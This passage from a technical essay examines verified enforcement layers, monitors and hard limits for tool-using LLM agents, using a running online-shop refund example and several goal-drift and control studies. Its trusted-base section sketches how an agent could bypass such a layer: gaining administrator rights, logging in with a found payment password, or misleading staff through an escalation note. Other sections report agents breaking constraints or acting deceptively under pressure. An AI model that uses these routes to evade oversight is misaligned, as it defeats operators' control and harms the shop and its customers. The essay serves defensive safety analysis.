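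On Agent Security Bench, a set of attacks on tool-using agents, VeriGuard reduced the attack success rate to zero with all four models tested. A simpler baseline, which gave a language model the same information and asked whether the action complied, also reached zero without a proof. VeriGuard's agents completed more of their tasks, between 57.1% and 85.1% depending on the model, compared with 40.2% to 68.3% for the baseline. When Miculicich and colleagues added VeriGuard's stages one at a time, the attack success rate reached zero before they added the formal proof, so the benchmark can't show whether the proof made agents any safer.

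The proof also doesn't cover what the layer does after the function returns its verdict. The researchers tested several responses to a violation with one model. 11.9% of attacks succeeded when the layer only told the agent about the violation and asked for a new plan, and none succeeded when it also blocked the tool call.

| Work | What the proof covers | What the researchers tested | What they assume |
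|---|---|---|---|
| Moon and Varshney | Every boundary event obeys the policy, for any sequence of typed actions | The compiled program, on permitted and forbidden actions | The policy is right, and every effect uses the interface |
| Koomullil | Each certified action meets its declared conditions | 18 planted unsafe actions | The conditions are complete, and the modelled state matches the real one |
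| Miculicich and colleagues | The policy function meets its constraints | Unit tests and attack benchmarks | The constraints match the user's intent, and the extracted arguments are right |

Miculicich and colleagues say that a user has to check the constraints by hand. In their review, Dantas and colleagues found no approach that was sound, complete and scalable while also preserving the meaning of the original requirements and the agent's usefulness. They gave their lowest certainty rating to the evidence for seven of the field's nine main claims.

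### Guaranteed Safe AI

A verified layer can prove that no refund call names the wrong card, but the shop cares about where the money ends up. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose extending the proof from the software into the world. Their design has a *world model*, which describes what could follow from each output of an AI system, a safety specification, and a verifier that checks the output against the specification according to the world model. The result may be a bound on a probability, such as

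$$\Pr\nolimits_M(\text{the specification fails before time } T) \le \varepsilon,$$

where the subscript is a reminder that the probability comes from the world model $M$.

The world model doesn't have to be exact. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the proposal by one of its co-authors, asks instead for a *sound over-approximation*, which allows everything that can really happen and possibly more. If the real outcomes of action $a$ in state $x$ satisfy

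$$\mathrm{Real}(x,a) \subseteq \mathrm{Model}(x,a),$$

then whatever holds for every outcome in the model also holds for every real one.

Suppose the payment system sometimes redirects a refund from a closed card to another card on the customer's account. A world model could allow such a refund to reach any card on that account. A verifier using this model can prove that the refund reaches one of the customer's cards, but not that it reaches the card used for the purchase. Allowing more outcomes makes the model easier to get right but weakens what a verifier can prove with it, to the point that a model allowing every outcome would be sound but useless for proving anything.

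### Objections about the physical world

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols and that we have no such system for most of the world. The software for the Perseverance rover's lander went through formal verification, which covered bugs in the program but not whether the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis Dickson cites attributes roughly 20% of the failure risk to software. On those figures, about 40% of missions would still fail with perfect software.

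Biology is harder to model than a landing. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus would harm people would require simulating it in a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The model would also need data about the body's starting state, and Google researchers produced 1.4 petabytes by mapping about a millionth of a human brain.

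Dickson expects AI to help with proving theorems but sees much less evidence that it will soon help with modelling and specification. Even with a valid proof, a buyer has no simple way to confirm that the proof describes the machine in front of them or the chatbot they are connected to.

According to the defence of the proposal, sound over-approximation removes the need for exact models and complete starting data. Martinez Suñe adds that the specification can include probabilities, so the approach doesn't depend on a failure rate of zero. A commenter on Dickson's post points out that the proposals include narrower goals than modelling a whole body, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain known pathogens. This is a fair correction, since checking sequences against a fixed list doesn't require simulating a patient, though the check would miss any harmful sequence that wasn't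 on the list.

The harder question is whether an over-approximation can be both sound and tight enough to be useful. The defence cites a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, whose designers simulated the contact between ball and rubber with three extra springs. The robot beats most people, but the defence concedes that the approximation has no certified error bound. The example therefore supports the claim that simple models can be useful, but not that they can be sound. In the comments on the defence, one critic calls the prospect of useful sound over-approximations "risible", and another commenter asks what such an over-approximation of human psychology would look like. That question is especially relevant to language models, because they affect the world mostly through people who read their text.

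The first critic also argues that if the guarantee were real, the runtime monitoring the defence recommends would be pointless. This objection is weaker, because the guarantee depends on the world model. A monitor can detect when observations depart from that model and hand control to a fallback, as Mitsch and Platzer's monitors do for physical systems. Verifying only a short period at a time also helps, provided a fallback can still recover at the end of each period.

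### From guarantees to tools

The largest public programme built on these ideas, run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), had planned to fund specialised AI systems that would use its verification tools. In November 2025, ARIA announced in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* that it would broaden the tools instead, because general-purpose AI had advanced faster than expected. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page now lists the strand for specialised systems as cancelled.

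ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* describes an open-source toolkit that fleets of AI agents would use to produce formally verified software and other artefacts. The programme will apply it to cybersecurity first. Dalrymple, who led the programme, is now its technical adviser.

ARIA says its vision hasn't changed, but in practice the new focus is on software, where engineers can often define the relevant states exactly and the critics already accept that proofs are useful. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to build verified software but doesn't regard it as a substitute for AI safety work. Language models wrote the proofs for containment verification in a few million tokens, which is some evidence for ARIA's bet. The empty property for the document agent supports Dickson's view that specification will remain the harder part.

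### What people still have to trust

The *trusted base* is everything that has to work correctly for a proof to be true of the running system, without being covered by the proof. For the shop's queue, it includes the following:

| Trusted part | How a refund could go wrong despite a valid proof |
|---|---|
| Specification | The rule doesn't mention amounts, so a £4,000 refund on a £40 order passes |
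| Payment records | The record for order 1182 contains the wrong card |
| Translation into typed actions | A call lists the card twice; the layer reads 4417 and the payment system reads 9052 |
| Verifier and compiler | A compiler bug removes the comparison from the running program |
| Operating system and hardware | The agent gains administrator rights and edits the queue directly |
| Completeness of the interface | The agent finds a password for the payment system and logs in without the layer |

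The shop can reduce some of these risks. It can easily add the amount to the specification once somebody notices the omission. The layer can avoid the double reading of a call by discarding the model's text and building a new call from the values it checked. Keeping payment passwords off any machine the agent can reach closes one way around the interface, but a proof about the layer can't rule out others.

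Operating systems are harder to prove correct because they are so large. Moon and Varshney cite a flaw in the Linux kernel, disclosed in April 2026, that let ordinary programs gain extra privileges and had gone unnoticed for nearly a decade. Engineers have verified a much smaller kernel, seL4, but even that proof assumes the hardware works.

The agent can also get around the layer through people. Suppose it calls `escalate(1182)` and adds a note that the customer originally paid with card 9052. The layer permits the call because escalating a case moves no money, but a staff member who trusts the note may then send the refund to 9052 by hand. $J$ still holds for the layer's own lists, but the shop depends on that person to check the payment record.

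## Whether enforced invariants prevent drift

The proof about the shop's queue covers refunds to the wrong card and nothing else. An agent can keep that rule for a thousand steps while it garbles records, loses sight of its task or spends far too much. Drift of this sort takes at least four forms:

| Kind of drift | Example in the online shop |
|---|---|
| Accumulating errors | Each update to the product catalogue damages a few entries |
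| Loss of the original goal | The agent starts by clearing old complaints and ends up rewriting the complaints policy |
| Worsening conduct under pressure | After ten angry messages, the agent promises a refund that the shop doesn't owe |
| Permitted steps with a forbidden sum | Five purchases of £45 each respect a £50 limit and break a £200 budget |

An invariant over the right variables can stop the overspending completely. It does much less about the rest.

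### Accumulating errors and pressure

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tested 19 models on *DELEGATE-52*, a benchmark that measures how errors accumulate as models edit documents from 52 professional fields, including source code and music notation. After 20 interactions, three frontier models of the time (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) had corrupted 25% of the content on average, and the other models did worse. The errors were sparse and severe, though they added up to the same total as a steady loss of 1.4% per interaction. Giving the models tools didn't help. Larger documents, longer interactions and irrelevant files made the damage worse. A rule about which files the models may change would have allowed every harmful edit, because their task was to edit these documents.

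*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, describes a different pattern in Vending-Bench, where agents run a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models make a profit in most runs, but every model has some runs that collapse into a loop from which it rarely recovers. This looks more like a small chance, at each step, of entering a state that is almost impossible to leave than like gradual decay. The collapses don't clearly correlate with how full the context window is, so a shortage of memory probably doesn't fully explain them.

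*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) cites benchmarks in which many frontier models broke constraints or acted deceptively under pressure, and newer generations weren't reliably safer. It also notes that testers have no standard criterion for goal drift, only a few early proposals.

### Measuring the loss of a goal

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put language models in charge of a fictional investment fund. The prompt told each model either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio, and serving one goal meant neglecting the other. News articles and emails then argued for the other goal, without ever ordering the model to switch. If $\phi_b$ is the share of the budget that the model puts into the right stocks without pressure, and $\phi_e$ the share with pressure, the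 drift score is

$$GD = \max(0,\ \phi_b - \phi_e).$$

A fall from 80% to 60% scores 0.2. With a prompt that only stated the goal, four models from 2024 scored 0.51 to 0.93 over 30 simulated quarters when the goal was profit, and 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. A more emphatic prompt reduced the scores significantly.

In a harder test, the model's instructions were to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, then return to cutting emissions and sell its high-emission stocks. Models drifted more when the profit phase was longer, and they drifted more by keeping old stocks than by buying new ones that conflicted with the goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no such purchases in 240 runs, but under the hardest conditions it still kept a few stocks it should have sold.

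An enforcement layer that checks proposed actions has trouble enforcing a requirement to act. It could block every purchase of a high-emission stock, but it would have nothing to block if the model kept the high-emission stocks it already held. To enforce a sale, the layer would need a deadline and the ability to place the sell order itself.

When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with filler of the same length, most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instruction explains little of it. They think the models were continuing the pattern of behaviour in their context, though most of the correlations behind this explanation weren't statistically significant.

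Models from 2025 drift much less under the same pressure. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found almost no drift over 30 quarters in any model except GPT-4o-mini, included for comparison. When each newer model took over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently kept to the assigned goal. After a long goal-switching run, only GPT-5.1 consistently kept to it. Most of the others identified the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but kept the old stocks. A fallback model that reads the main agent's transcript could inherit drift in the same way.

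A second setting shows that drift and harm differ. Menon and colleagues told models to order an emergency-room queue with insured patients first, while messages and simulated deaths gave them reason to put the sickest first. Most recent models stuck to the assigned goal, which counts as success on the drift score, though many people would think better of a model that switched to putting the sickest first.

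Long-running agents often *compact* their context by replacing older text with a summary, and *Governance Decay* (2026) reports that this can silently erase an operator's rules. Widely shared norms survive, but rules specific to one deployment, such as the shop's refund rule, tend to be lost. Keeping those rules apart from the text to be summarised adds little overhead, but it works only for rules that software can extract verbatim, and an attacker who impersonates the operator can defeat it. Compaction can't remove a rule in the enforcement layer, because that rule was never in the context.

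### When drift becomes catastrophic

Most of the drift in these experiments would be easy to undo, since a fund can sell stocks it shouldn't have bought. For hard limits, a failure is *catastrophic* if it does severe harm that nobody can reverse with the means available at the time. Sending £40 to the wrong card isn't severe enough to count, even if the shop never recovers the money. Deleting the order database isn't catastrophic if last night's backup works, but it is if the agent has already deleted the backups.

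The definition does not depend on the cause, so one bad command and a thousand slightly bad ones count alike. It also suggests that an invariant could limit the size of the harm or protect the means of reversing it. The invariant "no tool call deletes a backup" protects the means of reversal, is easy to check, and can be written without predicting how the agent will drift.

### Invariance is not stability

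An invariant keeps a process inside a set, but it doesn't move the process towards anything. Control theorists call a target *asymptotically stable* if a process that starts near it stays near it and converges to it. The usual proof needs a *Lyapunov function* $V$, which is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step until the process arrives:

$$V(x_{t+1}) < V(x_t) \quad\text{whenever } x_t \text{ is not the target.}$$

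The process then converges under some technical conditions. The discrete barrier condition is much weaker because it only limits how fast $b$ may fall towards zero.

Suppose a car's destination is at position 0 and there is a wall at position 10, so that $b(x) = 10 - x$. A faulty controller moves the car halfway towards position 9 at every step. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the barrier value may fall by no more than half at each step, and the car passes every check:

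| Step | Position | Barrier value | Lowest value allowed | Distance to destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9 | n/a | 1 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 2.5 | 7 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 1.5 | 8 |
| 4 | 8.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 8.5 |

The car never hits the wall or reaches its destination. If $V$ is the distance to the destination, the Lyapunov condition fails at the first step.

To prove that a loop ends, program verifiers use a counterpart called a *ranking function*, a whole number that falls on every pass and can't go below zero. The shop's count of unanswered requests doesn't qualify, because new customers keep raising it. A more serious problem is that a gate can only block steps that fail to lower $V$. If the agent proposes no step that lowers it, the run halts. Enforcing progress requires a fallback that can always find a useful step, and such a fallback could do the task without the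 agent.

Nobody knows a suitable $V$ for open-ended work either. A researcher who abandons a bad plan may seem further from the answer than before, so a rule requiring progress at every step would forbid abandoning it. The barrier Lyapunov function that Singh and colleagues used doesn't solve this problem, because its target is a certain distance from the edge of the safe set, not a finished task.

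### Adding the running total

An invariant can prevent some drift if the state includes the right variable. Suppose an agent buys office supplies with a limit of £50 per purchase, and the shop's monthly budget is £200.

| Purchase | Amount | At most £50? | Running total | At most £200? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £45 | Yes | £45 | Yes |
| 2 | £45 | Yes | £90 | Yes |
| 3 | £45 | Yes | £135 | Yes |
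| 4 | £45 | Yes | £180 | Yes |
| 5 | £45 | Yes | £225 | No |

The limit per purchase holds throughout, but it can't detect the overspending, which appears only in the total. Let $S$ be the total spent so far. The layer now pays an amount $a$ only if $S + a \le 200$, and then adds $a$ to $S$. The total starts at zero and changes only through this check, so $S \le 200$ in every reachable state. Lamport's device of adding a record to the state lets an invariant on the current state express a limit on the whole history.

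A £200 spending limit works only if spending is counted correctly. Checking the total and adding to it must be a single operation. Otherwise, two copies of the agent that both read a total of £160 could each spend £40 and reach £240. The total must also carry over between sessions, because ten sessions that each start at zero could spend £2,000. A commitment such as a phone contract should count at its full price from the start.

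Some cumulative effects have no natural unit of measurement. For example, an agent might reveal a customer's postcode, date of birth and employer in three separate replies, each permitted on its own, and together these would identify the customer. The layer could keep a set of disclosed facts and forbid certain combinations, but somebody has to think of those combinations in advance.

### Repair over a long run

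interwhen also repairs a run after a verifier finds a violation. Bhat and colleagues analyse the effect over many steps with a Markov chain that has two states, compliant and in violation. Their main text defines compliance by what the verifier reports, and their appendix by whether the run really complies. Only the appendix's version fits the rest of the model, since a verifier can't miss a violation if its own report decides what counts as one. The values below are illustrative, not measured:

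| Symbol | Probability that | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $\delta$ | a compliant run breaks a rule at the next step | 0.02 |
| $\gamma$ | a run in violation recovers unaided | 0.01 |
| $\beta'$ | the verifier passes a compliant state | 0.98 |
| $\beta$ | the verifier catches a violation | 0.80 |
| $\phi_{\text{safe}}$ | a compliant run stays compliant after a false alarm | 0.95 |
| $\phi_{\text{fix}}$ | feedback repairs a violation that the verifier caught | 0.60 |

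With the verifier running, the probability of staying compliant for one more step is

$$p_{\text{stay}} = \beta'(1-\delta) + (1-\beta')\,\phi_{\text{safe}} = 0.9794,$$

and the probability of returning from a violation is

$$p_{\text{return}} = \beta\,\phi_{\text{fix}} + (1-\beta)\,\gamma = 0.482.$$

In the long run, the share of steps in compliance settles at

$$\frac{p_{\text{return}}}{1 - p_{\text{stay}} + p_{\text{return}}} = \frac{0.482}{0.5026} \approx 96\%.$$

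Without the verifier it is $\gamma/(\gamma+\delta)$, or 33%. The verifier greatly improves this figure, but it barely changes the probability that a run goes 100 steps without breaking a rule, which is $0.9794^{100}$, about 12%, with the verifier and $0.98^{100}$, about 13%, without it.

| Measure | Unmonitored | With repair |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run share of steps in compliance | 33% | 96% |
| 100-step runs with no violation at all | 13% | 12% |
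| Average length of a violation | 100 steps | 2 steps |
| New violations per 1,000 steps, in the long run | 7 | 20 |

Better detection and repair can't make a first violation less likely, because neither $\beta$ nor $\phi_{\text{fix}}$ appears in $p_{\text{stay}}$. The repaired run does slightly worse because false alarms sometimes push a compliant run into violation. Bhat and colleagues prove that their method helps at every horizon only if the verifier raises no false alarms, or if a false alarm is no riskier than carrying on. These values don't meet that condition, since 0.95 is below 0.98, and after one step the monitored run is very slightly less likely to be compliant. From the second step onward, it is more likely to be compliant.

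New violations become almost three times as frequent because a repaired run can break the rule again. Whether this matters depends on when the harm happens. When a faulty assumption does damage for as long as it stays in the plan, the shop benefits from cutting that time from 100 steps to two. But if all the harm happens at the moment of violation, as when money leaves the shop, repair always comes too late. The chain's recovery probabilities should be zero for such a rule, and long-run compliance then falls to zero with or without the verifier.

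Repair limits how long a violation lasts, but preventing one requires a gate that checks each action before it takes effect. Suppose the gate uses the same verifier, still catches 80% of bad actions, and a blocked action does no harm. The chance of a violation per step then drops from 2% to 0.4%, and about 67% of 100-step runs finish without one. An exact check of typed arguments would raise that share to 100%. interwhen holds write calls until its verifiers finish, but the chain doesn't model this.

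### Monitors aimed at drift

A gate can only catch drift that breaks a rule, and much drift doesn't break any. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes a supervisor trained with reinforcement learning to detect and correct such drift. Two other designs from 2026 monitor simpler signals.

Or (2026), in *Kalman-Inspired Runtime Stability and Recovery in Hybrid Reasoning Systems*, borrows from the Kalman filter, an algorithm that tracks a moving object by predicting each measurement and correcting itself by the difference. Or's agent searches for passages to answer a question. At each step, the software compares a vector $\hat y_t$ for the evidence the agent expects with a vector $y_t$ for the passage it retrieves:

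$$\nu_t = 1 - \cos(\hat y_t, y_t), \qquad D_t = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{k=0}^{2} \frac{\nu_{t-k}^2}{S},$$

where $S$ is a fixed scale from undisturbed runs. An alarm goes off when $D_t$ exceeds the 95th percentile of its undisturbed values. The controller then tries a fallback tool, gives new evidence less weight, and partly rolls back the agent's state. It counts the run as recovered once $D_t$ falls below 85% of the threshold.

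The test used 120 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that each take several passages to answer, with 30 steps per question. From step 5, the search tool received a query for a different question. The monitor raised an alarm in 79% of runs, on average 7.8 steps after the fault began, but only 3% of those runs (about three) recovered. Recovery rose to 11% without the rollback and to 19% without the reduced weight on new evidence, so both parts reduced recovery by Or's own measure. No runs recovered without the fallback tool, as expected when the fault is in the search tool.

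The unprotected agent's state gradually absorbed the wrong passages, its expectations came to match them, and the mismatch shrank. The same criterion detected drift in only 7% of these runs, although they had moved much further from the original question. The signal therefore detects a change in progress and can fade once the change is complete. It would presumably also react when a customer asks a new, legitimate question. Stability in this sense doesn't imply correctness, as Or acknowledges. The paper claims that alarms came before task failure, but it reports no failure rates to support this and no false-alarm rate for undisturbed runs.

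Gubernaut watches the mood of the conversation instead. Sharma (2026), in *Gubernaut*, has a small language model rate each incoming message for intensity $I$, from 0 to 1, and for valence $v$, from −1 (hostile) to +1 (friendly). A fixed formula then updates a variable called arousal:

$$P = I \cdot \max(0, -v), \qquad \text{arousal} \leftarrow \text{arousal} + gP - d,$$

with constants $g$ and $d$ and limits on the range. When arousal is high, or a single message is hostile enough, the controller tells the main model to respond to the evidence and not the emotion, and lowers its sampling temperature. Repetitive input triggers an instruction to find a new angle.

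GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3 each answered hostile messages with and without the controller, and all four then rated every reply for reactivity on a scale from 1 to 5. Replies with the controller were calmer in 15 of the 16 pairings of writer and judge, significantly so in 13. Sharma had set a target of all 16 in advance and reports missing it. The average improvement ranged from 1.48 points for Gemini to 0.10 for GPT-5.5, which was already calm without the controller.

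The formula subtracts $d$ at every step, so arousal has to fall once the hostility stops. The fall in arousal after the attacker apologises is therefore weak evidence for a working feedback loop, although it is the paper's clearest. The replies also stayed calm, which is better evidence, but a plain instruction to stay calm might achieve the same result. Sharma, who founded Gubernaut Research, hasn't yet compared the controller with such an instruction.

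Neither signal has been shown to predict harm. A customer who furiously demands her £40 back on the correct card might score $I = 0.9$ and $v = -0.8$, which gives $P = 0.72$, while a polite fraudster who asks for the money on card 9052 gives $P = 0$. Sharma acknowledges that valence measures "tone, not intent". The controller takes only numbers as input, so nobody can plant instructions in it, but those numbers come from a model that reads the attacker's text. ReGuard comes closer to measuring harm because it learned from simulated outcomes, though it also approved many actions from which it couldn't recover.

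### Hard limits, for and against

A hard limit doesn't depend on knowing why an agent drifts. If the trusted base works, the £200 budget caps the loss from purchases whether the agent misread an invoice, inherited another model's habits or lost its instructions to compaction. The proof covers runs of any length, which no test can do, and *Governance Decay* gives a concrete reason to keep the limit outside the model's context. Agent-C's adversarial tests, in which no attack succeeded, also support using hard limits. However, those tests used short customer-service tasks, and neither of the goal-drift studies put an enforcement layer around its agents, so the argument for long runs rests mainly on the proof.

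The proof bounds only the losses that someone thought to count. The corrupted documents are the best evidence against relying on limits alone, because the models corrupted a quarter of the content while making edits they were assigned to make. The shop could cap daily edits, but a cap low enough to prevent the damage would also prevent the models from doing the job. Bhat and colleagues name missing rules as a limitation of their system, especially where a policy leaves its requirements implicit, and most of their gain on the telecom tasks came from checks that weren't in the written policy.

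Limits can also create false confidence. An operator who sees 96% compliance may not realize that seven runs in eight contained a violation. A safeguard can also stop working without affecting the test results. In one of Sharma's practice runs, a fault in the test software kept the valence score from reaching the controller, so its response to hostility never engaged. The run still met its targets, helped by a calm default instruction and a lower temperature. Moon and Varshney's verifier likewise accepted a safety property that restricted nothing. The shop can catch some of these failures by regularly attempting a forbidden refund on a dummy order and confirming that its layer blocks it.
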